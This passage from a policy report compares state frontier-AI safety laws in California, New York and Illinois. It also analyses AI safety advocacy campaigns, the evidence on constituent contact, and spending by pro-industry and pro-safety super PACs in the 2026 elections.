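OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while TechNet objected to it. Anthropic's letter on SB 53 suggests why a large developer might accept such a law. Anthropic already did much of what SB 53 required, and it wanted its competitors to face the same duties. By 2026, it had to comply with SB 53 in California, so a similar law in Illinois would add little apart from the audits. An independent audit could help a developer persuade customers and politicians that it keeps its promises.

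OpenAI's support was more surprising because it had subpoenaed Encode in 2025, but similar commercial reasons may explain it. OpenAI's later support for California's bill on independent auditors suggests that it had come to see audits as acceptable, or at least as better than the alternatives. Supporting a moderate state law may also help a company argue that Congress should adopt the same law nationally.

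TechNet, which represents many companies, had already opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. SB 315 goes further on several points TechNet had disputed. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of SB 53's 15 days, allows penalties of $3 million for repeat violations and has no period for correcting mistakes. It also adds the audits that California had dropped.

### The three laws compared

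The table uses the final texts. "Full duties" means publishing and following a safety framework and meeting the other duties that apply only to large developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits on 1 January 2028 |
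| Companies with full duties | Trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
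| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Developers pay for administration | No | Yes | Yes |

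The penalties in the table are for companies that fail to meet their duties. None of the laws lets a private person sue a developer for violating the safety framework or reporting rules.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the text shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard. Levi and colleagues, at another law firm, describe the three laws as part of an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are reasonable. The duties overlap so much that an incident report that meets the 72-hour deadline will also meet California's. But developers will have to deal with three sets of officials and file ownership statements every year in Illinois and every two years in New York.

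This extra work is a weak argument against the laws because it falls mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument would be stronger if a dozen states passed their own versions with different definitions. The Illinois audits are already a substantial difference because they have "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

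All three state laws allow for a federal standard. California and New York can let a developer follow equivalent federal rules on incident reports instead of the state's rules. Illinois offers the same option for its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits at least as strict as its own. A voluntary federal scheme, or a federal law that only required disclosure, would therefore not exempt a company from the Illinois requirements unless Congress also overrode them.

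### Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah

Encode and the Secure AI Project also promoted safety-plan bills in three Republican-controlled states. The Washington Examiner used public records to trace these campaigns in early 2026.

In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same law firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other in early January. On 15 January, a Republican introduced the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would make companies that operate AI chatbots write and publish safety plans. By mid-March, the groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state, not counting staff time. Encode had reported spending the same amount on federal lobbying in a whole quarter of the previous year.

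In Tennessee, the groups registered lobbyists before two Republicans introduced a similar bill. The groups also ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, although they are based in Washington and San Francisco. The campaign's main argument was that a poll showed overwhelming support for the bill.

The Utah campaign for HB 286 went furthest in appealing directly to voters. Encode, which supported the bill, paid for a poll that found broad support for it, then quoted the results in mass text messages urging people to contact their representatives. Encode also donated $10,000 to Representative Doug Fiefia's campaign in January, days before he introduced the bill.

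The Washington Examiner presents this sequence as a sign that outside groups with left-wing ties were behind the bills. The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three legislatures begin their sessions in January and most groups with an interest in a bill would register lobbyists around then. The shared law firm suggests coordination, but Encode and the Secure AI Project had already publicly co-sponsored SB 53.

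The similarity between the Utah and Nebraska bills is better evidence of the groups' influence, because legislators in different states are unlikely to write such similar bills independently. But a shared template does not show that anyone pressured the legislators to adopt it. Lobbying and campaign records show who paid whom and when, but not who wrote a bill or whether its author already wanted one. Fiefia continued to defend state AI laws in public long after the donation.

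The donation is harder to dismiss. Even if Fiefia had already decided to introduce HB 286, a payment days earlier from a group that wanted the bill gave opponents an easy criticism. Safety groups would probably sharply criticise an AI company that did the same before a bill it wanted.

Both groups stressed to the newspaper that they work with both parties. The Secure AI Project said that the public supports limits on AI in every state where it works, and that this explains much of the interest it receives from elected officials. National polls are consistent with the claim about public support, but how these three bills began remains unclear because the group did not name the legislators who had contacted it.

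Critics of the bills argued that rigid safety plans would create technical burdens and repeated the industry's complaint about differing state rules. Supporters answered that Congress was moving too slowly. These were much the same arguments legislators had heard in California, but Republican legislators also had to consider that a president from their own party opposed state AI regulation.

That opposition directly affected HB 286 when the White House sent a letter against it. The White House called the bill "unfixable", according to a Broadband Breakfast headline, and the bill died. Fiefia had little to negotiate over, because no amendment could satisfy an opponent that objected to the state acting at all. Wiener, by contrast, could remove audits and lower penalties to reassure his opponents, and Hochul had a list of changes that would secure her signature.

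The letter may not have been the only reason Utah's bill died, since legislatures let many bills die for lack of time or interest. But the White House had more influence over Utah's Republicans than over Newsom, Hochul or Pritzker, who are Democrats and risked little politically by opposing Trump. Utah could also have lost broadband money under Trump's executive order if it had passed the bill. When Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law in July 2026, Nebraska and Tennessee had not passed one either.

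## Mobilising the public

Encode texted voters in Utah to ask for a minute of their time in support of a bill, but the bill failed. Other groups ask for much more, including weekly volunteer work and trips to Washington. All of them want lawmakers to believe that voters care enough about AI to remember how their representative handled it.

| Method | What a citizen does | What the group spends |
|---|---|---|
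| Prewritten messages | Enters an address and presses send | Mostly software and staff time |
| Local chapters and office visits | Attends meetings, or spends days training and lobbying in Washington | Organisers' time |
| Open letters and advertising | Signs a statement or watches an advertisement | Little for a letter, millions of dollars for a national advertising campaign |
| Protest and boycott | Attends a demonstration or gives up a product | Little money, but some risk to its reputation |

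### Prewritten messages

ControlAI's website finds a user's lawmakers and drafts a message to them. According to its *Take Action* page, this takes British users less than a minute. By June 2026, ControlAI had counted more than 195,000 messages to elected officials in support of a ban on superintelligence.

Other groups offer similar tools. Users of the Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* page can edit the draft before sending it. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* form changes the text according to the issues a sender picks, which should reduce the number of identical emails an office receives.

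*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had sent more than 160,000 messages by January 2026, an average of about five each. An American who used ControlAI's tool twice could have sent six, writing each time to two senators and one representative.

British subscribers account for only a little over 10,000 emails, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. That leaves roughly 185,000 messages for Congress. If every American user wrote to both senators and their representative, the messages would divide as follows:

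- about 1,230 for each of the 100 Senate offices, or 24 a week over a year
- about 140 for each of the 435 House offices, or fewer than three a week

*Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence, reports that a congressional office received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 a week more recently. The reviewer, who supports such campaigns, could not trace the newer figure to a primary source. If 3,000 is right, ControlAI's messages made up less than 1% of a typical senator's mail and about 0.1% of a House member's. Even if all 30,000 senders had been American, the average House district would have had only 69 of them. A member might still notice 69 people if nobody else was writing about superintelligence.

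In Britain, lgonza and a co-author credit the emails with persuading five to ten of the 125 parliamentarians who had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026. That is at least 1,000 emails for each of those signatures. ControlAI's briefings produced most of the others. Both writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI, so they had no obvious reason to underrate the emails.

What a supporter count shows also depends on how the group recruited its supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* describes how Build American AI, a pro-industry group, spent almost $500,000 building a supporter list, mostly through paid advertisements, and then presented it as grassroots activism. Brad Carson of Public First Action called the list "vaporware". A congressional aide could reasonably ask the safety groups how they recruited theirs.

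### Whether contact changes votes

The best evidence that constituents can change a legislator's vote comes from Michigan. In 2011, a health charity there campaigned for a bill requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole turned part of that campaign into an experiment, reported in *Call Your Legislator* (2015).

Researchers randomly assigned state legislators to receive 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. Over two weeks, a consulting firm telephoned people in the chosen districts, told them about a boy who had killed himself after an assault by older students, and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately.

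Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Calls beyond the first 22 made no detectable difference, although the study was too small to rule one out. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most subjects that a handful of calls is enough. The effect did not clearly vary with a legislator's party or the closeness of their last election.

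An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found a larger effect, 20 percentage points, from an average of three emails per legislator. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that these were probably mostly form letters. That casts doubt on the common advice that form letters are useless, but each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. A campaign would need to send a typical member of the US House about 760 emails to match that rate of one per thousand constituents. ControlAI's tool has produced perhaps a fifth of that number per House office over a year, with no vote coming up.

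In surveys, congressional staff rate personal messages from constituents above form letters, and even above lobbyists. The comparison with lobbyists deserves less trust than the one with form letters, because staff have an obvious reason to tell a researcher that they listen to constituents. Personal letters also take about ten times as long to write as form letters, so a group that insisted on them would lose many of its senders.

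The Michigan result probably applies best to little-known state bills on AI. PauseAI US has a phone tool that works much like the Michigan calls but targets Congress. According to *Grassroots action workshop*, an announcement for one of the group's training events, the tool connects a caller to three Washington offices in turn and supplies a script. Its users have already joined the cause, whereas the Michigan firm phoned ordinary constituents.

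Bergan expected smaller effects on well-publicised and polarising issues. AI was neither when most of these groups started, but by the autumn of 2026 President Trump was calling the danger a hoax and both parties were campaigning on AI. The anti-bullying bill had some conservative opponents, but it did not face an industry that could spend millions against it.

*Talking to Congress*, another review by supporters of such campaigns, quotes research that found members of Congress "highly responsive to constituency opinion on salient political issues". The two findings are compatible. A few calls may be all a legislator hears about an obscure bill, while on a prominent one the legislator follows opinion in the district and one more email adds little.

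The experiments also measured final votes, but Congress has held hardly any on AI safety. One exception was the Senate's vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Before that vote, Demand Progress (2025) had led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about AI policy, and had joined Encode and the Technology Oversight Project in tracking senators' votes. Its campaign had a specific vote to influence and involved more than three times as many people as ControlAI had recruited in two countries by the following January. But the vote was too lopsided to credit to any one campaign.

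### Local chapters and visits to offices

PauseAI US asks its supporters for much more time. It expects its volunteer local leaders to work 5 to 10 hours a week.

In April 2026, PauseAI US brought volunteers from across the country to Washington for an event called PauseCon. The group's *PauseCon US* sets out a full day of training on Sunday, meetings with each participant's House and Senate offices (about three per person) on Monday, a protest outside the Capitol that afternoon, and any remaining meetings on Tuesday.

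*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), a post by someone who attended in a personal capacity, describes the event as productive and fun. Local organisers swapped methods, such as recruiting at festivals and returning repeatedly to the same representative. The attendee disagreed with PauseAI less than expected and left more willing to support it. That is a good sign for recruitment, but the post doesn't show what the congressional aides thought.

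The randomised trial of donors and constituents suggests that most of these volunteers met junior staff. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* argues that a meeting may still have an outsized effect because so few people ask for one.

Volunteers can also lobby without travelling. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, a guide by an organiser who did this, recommends forming a coalition of local groups, listing them on a simple website and asking for a meeting at the member's district office. Such meetings often happen within a week. For a senator, the guide suggests using the meeting to get the name of the Washington aide who works on AI. This approach takes almost no money, only the organiser's time, and a coalition of familiar local organisations may seem more representative than a single national group.

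ControlAI has started Citizens Chapters, which it presents as social groups where people worried about AI can meet and act together. Humans in Control (HIC) is building chapters of volunteers to go to campaign events and ask candidates of every party what they would do about AI. HIC expects this to work best in competitive primaries. For now it is mostly recruiting and training people, so the approach has not yet been properly tested.

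### Open letters and advertising

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon and a co-founder of Apple among the other signatories. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The institute released a poll with the statement, and *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the public generally agreed with the statement.

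Signing takes seconds and doesn't commit anyone to doing more, so 50,000 signatures are weak evidence of how people will vote. Famous signatories are more useful, as ControlAI's adviser found when using an earlier statement in British briefings.

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute launched its Protect What's Human campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. The full $8 million would be at least two and a half times what ARI reported spending on federal lobbying from spring 2024 to the end of 2025. Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026) lists Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the first states. The institute put $1.2 million into television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026).

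The advertisements praise the hands that "built America" and argue that a machine cannot take pride in a day's work or teach a child right from wrong. They call for "commonsense safety standards", a much vaguer demand than the prohibition in the institute's Statement. One reason may be that messages about work and family appeal to more people than warnings about extinction do. Another may be that the limit on grassroots lobbying by charities generally doesn't apply to advertisements that name no bill. But this leaves viewers who are persuaded with no particular bill to support.

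The Alliance for Secure AI ran a cheaper campaign for a narrower audience. On 30 June 2025, it began a six-figure series of advertisements around Washington, with one version for the left and one for the right, according to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025).

| | Version for the right | Version for the left |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Fox News and Newsmax | MSNBC and CNN |
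| Speakers | Ted Cruz, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon | Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcaster, and Bernie Sanders |
| Message | Musk puts the odds of killer robots wiping out humanity at about 20%, and Bannon warns of lost jobs | AI will disrupt work more than anything before it |

The campaign began the day before the Senate voted on the moratorium. It used a clip of Cruz, who had pushed for the moratorium, asking Musk about the danger of AI. A speaker viewers already trust is probably more persuasive than an unfamiliar nonprofit. But neither clip specifies a law to support, and the two audiences may want different laws.

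### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute spent months preparing a shared platform before it put Sanders and Bannon on one stage. On 4 March 2026, it published a declaration of principles supported by faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Its 33 principles include keeping humans in charge of AI and holding companies accountable for its effects.

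The institute then organised the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day conference in Washington on 15 September. Speakers and guests included actors, clergy and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported nearly 300 people in the ballroom, while the Future of Life Institute's *Communications* page gives more than 650 "leaders & advocates". The figures could both be right, since people come and go during an all-day event.

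Sanders promoted his planned ban on superintelligence and hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to cut China off from American chips and knowledge and remove Chinese nationals from AI laboratories. "We're not doomers," he told the audience. NPR saw little sign that the two agreed on how to regulate AI.

A joint appearance makes it harder for opponents to dismiss concern about AI as one party's obsession, but it is much less help to a legislator writing a bill. Sanders wants to negotiate with China, and Bannon's measures would make it harder to win China's trust. Both men could, in principle, support requiring companies to keep control of their systems, but Sanders's bill went far beyond that.

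*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. The event may have encouraged her, but so may Jacob Coxon's resignation a week earlier, or the calls for a slowdown that leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI made that weekend.

### Boycott and protest

QuitGPT asks people to stop using ChatGPT, cancel paid subscriptions and tell others to do the same. Futurism reports that its organisers object to the use of an OpenAI model in recruitment for the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and to OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration, including a $25 million donation to a Trump super PAC by the company's president, Greg Brockman. They also blame ChatGPT for mental-health crises. Extinction is not their main complaint, and one organiser said in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview, that "we are not an anti-AI movement".

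The boycott grew after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Early on, organisers claimed more than 17,000 pledges, which TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* described as hard to verify. Later they claimed 2.5 million participants. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this total includes people who cancelled, pledged to leave or only shared the news on social media. Even if all of them had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

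For a group that fears superintelligence, the larger problem is that customers who leave OpenAI may move to another frontier developer. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the alternatives that QuitGPT recommends. Switching to either may punish OpenAI for its politics, but it also helps pay for a competitor's next model.

The organisers have since turned to politicians. They are using QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* campaign to ask candidates and officials to refuse money from Leading the Future, a super PAC whose founders include Brockman. More than 50 grassroots organisations have joined, including Indivisible and the climate group Sunrise, and the signers include Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan. This pledge is easier to check than a boycott because each signer is a named person with public campaign accounts.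 However, a politician whom the super PAC would never have supported gives up little by signing.

PauseAI US protests for a treaty to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, a demand closer to the safety groups' main concern. It promoted its April demonstration at the Capitol as its largest ever. Holding the protest on the same afternoon as the office visits let volunteers explain the protest's demands in private, but aides who disliked the protest could also associate it with the constituents they had just met.

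### Why public concern may not produce safety laws

Many people worry about AI, but less about the dangers these groups fear most. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and harm to human relationships, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April. Even after Coxon's resignation, AI as a whole was only a middling issue for voters, so a legislator can agree with worried constituents, do nothing and still expect to keep their votes.

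Anger at data centres is stronger in many places, and lawmakers can respond to it without regulating the companies' models. On the day of the Pro-Human Assembly, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. Speaker Mike Johnson opposed rushing into AI legislation and wanted companies to police safety themselves. Representatives could vote for the bill and tell voters that Congress had acted on AI.

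ControlAI stays out of data-centre campaigns, while HIC discusses data centres, jobs and scams alongside catastrophic risk, hoping that people who come for one concern will take up another. *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, a Resistbot open letter by a member of the public, similarly combines several concerns. It asks Congress for the superintelligence ban, the AI Kill Switch Act and oversight of data centres' land, water and energy use. The risk in this approach is that a congressional office could try to satisfy the letter's 686 signers by backing only the easiest request, probably data-centre oversight.

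Threats or violence by one supporter could do more damage than any of this. The groups tell people that a few companies may kill everyone, and someone who believes that could conclude that ordinary politics is too slow. PauseAI makes nonviolence part of its strategy, which reassured the PauseCon attendee. Opponents can also try to link activists to violence falsely. QuitGPT's organisers, who oppose the super PAC Leading the Future, allege that it ran a fake account named "Jonathan Doomer" that called for political violence in order to frame activists. Whether or not the allegation is true, the movement has no sure way to prove that such an account doesn't belong to one of its supporters, because anyone can join.

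## Spending money in elections

Members of Congress hear from worried constituents, but also from people who can fund campaigns against them. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It began with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

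Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake opposed Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and claimed credit within hours of his defeat. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it. A super PAC with that reputation can influence many politicians by attacking only a few. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thought Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says the group is looking for "champions" who can agree on a responsible national framework.

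Safety groups could not counter this threat by lobbying. A lobbyist may convince a representative that an audit bill is sensible, but cannot buy television time to defend the representative in a primary. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving because he did not want politicians to stay silent for fear of a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" opponent. Other donors gave the same reason and said it mattered more to them than a candidate's party or exact policies.

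### Public First and its super PACs

Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) that Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded, has three affiliated super PACs. Public First PAC works with both parties. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Carson leads, supports Democrats, and Stewart's Defending Our Values supports Republicans, according to Citation Needed, White's tracker of technology money in politics. Leading the Future has a similar structure, with Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Primary candidates probably find it easier to accept help from a committee that does not also fund the other party.

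Carson is also the president of ARI, so he leads both a group that lobbies members of Congress and one that can spend money on their elections. As with Stewart and the AI Policy Network, this may get ARI more attention from congressional offices, but it also makes presenting its advice as disinterested harder.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Both gifts came on the condition that the group not use them to influence any election, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). It can spend the money on lobbying and public education, including advertisements that discuss AI policy without telling viewers how to vote.

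The condition has less effect than it appears to. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's educational work, the group can put more of its other donations into elections. People at the company have also given money without that restriction. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei donated $1 million to the super PAC side, and that several employees together gave another $2.15 million in one quarter.

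By July, Public First's super PACs had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans. Most of the Democratic money was spent on supporting Alex Bores in New York, and the network had spent more on Republicans than on all other Democrats combined. That month, Public First Action also announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress and win conservative support for AI safeguards. The members included Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who had introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks.

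### Three other safety committees

| Committee | Money | Choice of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million raised by mid-October 2026 | Opposes candidates whom Leading the Future supports, including some Democrats |
| Tomorrow Together | $4 million in announced spending | Helps Democrats by attacking Republicans over AI in close races |
| ARI PAC | $162,500 raised from January to early June 2026 | Gives small sums directly to candidates in both parties |

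Two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June 2026, with backing from union members and AI safety researchers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Its director, Shaunna Thomas, wanted candidates who took the AI industry's money and opposed regulation to lose, and everyone to understand why.

The group spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Republican running for the House in Montana. Both lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, the Democrat who beat Gomez, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

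Tomorrow Together appeared only in October, when *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) listed it among the new safety committees. It is the most openly partisan of the four.

ARI PAC is an ordinary political action committee, so the law limits the size of each gift it makes. By early June it had given $107,000 to candidates and other committees. ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows $1,000 each for Suzanne Bonamici, a Democratic representative from Oregon, and Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. The donors listed include a technical employee of Anthropic and another of METR, who gave $5,000 each. Gifts of this size are more useful for introductions, since a campaign will usually know who sent it a cheque, than for influencing results, and they cannot decide an election.

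### The primary in New York's 12th district

The two networks spent the most against each other in a congressional race in Manhattan, in a district so heavily Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides the election. Leading the Future pledged to spend millions to defeat Bores, a state Assembly member who had co-written New York's RAISE Act.

In March, each network showed journalists a poll that suggested its own advertisements were working. Bores led in Public First's poll but not in Leading the Future's. The two sides had spent $2.55 million by then, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, which described the effect of the money as still very unclear.

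By the vote on 23 June, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million opposing Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member.

Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one and failed to elect Bores, the candidate it cared about most. He might have done worse without its advertisements, but the group lost the chance to show other politicians that writing a strong AI law could win them a seat in Congress. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that this was what the safety side had wanted from the race.

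Leading the Future had stopped Bores, an author of a state AI law, but not the policy. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so a vote for him over Bores was not a vote against AI rules. The attack might still have frightened politicians elsewhere, which was the aim of the Fairshake model. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an interview in The Intercept, reports that Bores thought the attack had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

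Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same amount again. Many OpenAI employees objected after the Bores race, and in September Brockman told staff in a message that he and his wife had no plans to donate more. He called the super PAC a "distraction" for people at the company, according to the message, which Common Dreams quotes from The New York Times.

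Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to the super PAC Leading the Future, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. The group reported no new donations in the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin think its founders underestimated how angry OpenAI's staff would be and how much AI safety donors would give in response.

The Bores campaign was probably only part of the reason OpenAI employees objected to the donation that autumn. The Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation were more recent than the New York primary and also gave them reason to object.

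### The November results

NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, gives results for both networks.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates supported | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |
| Success rate | 59% | 85% |

Leading the Future's success rate would rise to 90% if its preferred candidates won both undecided races. But a success rate is weak evidence of influence unless the candidates' chances were uncertain beforehand. A committee that supported 40 certain winners and eight candidates with even chances would expect about 44 victories out of 48, or 92%, even if its advertising persuaded nobody.

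White shows the same effect in Fairshake's 2026 record. The super PAC advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56%. About half its spending went to candidates who lost, including the opponent Sherrod Brown beat to return to the Senate.

Leading the Future also favoured likely winners, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Using federal records and independent race ratings, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In the autumn, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost after two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on her campaign.

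Spending on a safe seat can still matter if the primary is close. In March, Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, narrowly beat a progressive challenger with $1.6 million of help from Public First. She then won easily in November. The money may have mattered in the primary, so a success rate should count that result rather than her November victory. A fairer comparison would include only primaries and general elections that were close before a network began spending. Neither network's overall rate is limited to those contests.

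Both networks had better records in the primaries. By July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, and Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it supported Bores, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Lieu's website. Carson said at the time that his group would spend in 50 to 60 races, a figure that may have included state contests. It ended with 17 congressional candidates. Republicans generally did badly in November, and most of those whom either side had supported in the closest races lost.

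Public First's most useful victories may be those of two state legislators who know AI law well. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco after Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him. Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, also won with the network's help. They can explain to colleagues what state laws require and which of the companies' objections were hardest to answer. Public First's support may not have decided their races, however. San Francisco would have elected a Democrat anyway, and Wiener was already well known there.

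Winning candidates may also disappoint the networks that supported them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First had also run advertisements for him. Leading the Future put $200,000 behind Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Leading the Future's win rate would probably have been lower if these three had counted as wins only when they voted against new rules.

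### Why the published totals differ

Published figures for the same network can differ by tens of millions of dollars because they count different things. Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings are the best common measure of spending for or against federal candidates.

| Figure | Amount | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, announced | $140 million | Money that donors had promised |
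| Leading the Future, raised by July 2026 | $75.8 million | Donations in FEC filings |
| Leading the Future, spent | At least $54 million | Everything its committees paid for |
| Leading the Future, on federal races | About $37 million | $27.4 million in primaries and about $10 million afterwards |
| Public First, spent | More than $63 million | The group's own total |
| All AI super PACs | $79 million | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats |

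The fundraising totals that political groups announce can include donations that have been promised but not made. In early 2026, Leading the Future said it had raised more than $125 million, while its filings showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Brockman never gave the second $25 million he had promised.

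Total spending also includes more than campaigning for federal candidates. Leading the Future raised about $76 million and finished with just over $20 million, so roughly $55 million left its accounts, close to the $54 million in the Bloomberg report. Subtracting the $37 million for federal races from Bloomberg's figure leaves $17 million, which would have to cover staff, consultants, state contests such as the one in Florida, and any other purchases.

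Public First's own total is also too high to match White's tracker. If Leading the Future accounts for about $37 million of the tracker's $79 million, about $42 million remains for every other AI super PAC, which is at least $21 million less than Public First's total. Some of the difference could be state races, advertisements by its 501(c)(4) that did not tell people how to vote, and gifts to other committees, such as the $3 million to Wiener's supporters. Outsiders cannot check most of it, because a 501(c)(4) does not report such work to the FEC. The best-supported figure is therefore $79 million for the whole AI field, with perhaps half of it from committees that wanted stricter rules.

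Even the total for one race is uncertain. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting and opposing Bores. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.2 million leaves about $13 million from Public First, rather than $15 million.

Transfers can also cause double counting. In the second quarter, Leading the Future gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding up what all three committees paid out would count that $20 million twice, once when it was transferred and again when it was spent on advertisements. Committees report large expenditures within a day or two but most donations only periodically, which is probably why Public First's super PACs appeared to have spent more than twice what they had raised by July.

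### Hidden donors and hidden suppliers

Public First Action does not publish a full donor list, although Carson's side criticises a few rich people for trying to buy AI policy. Voters in North Carolina could see that a committee called Jobs and Democracy had helped Foushee, but could not see who had ultimately paid.

Leading the Future has published the names of its main donors. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave $50 million, and the Brockmans gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Those gifts made up almost all the money its super PACs had raised by July. Its affiliated 501(c)(4), Build American AI, does not name its donors.

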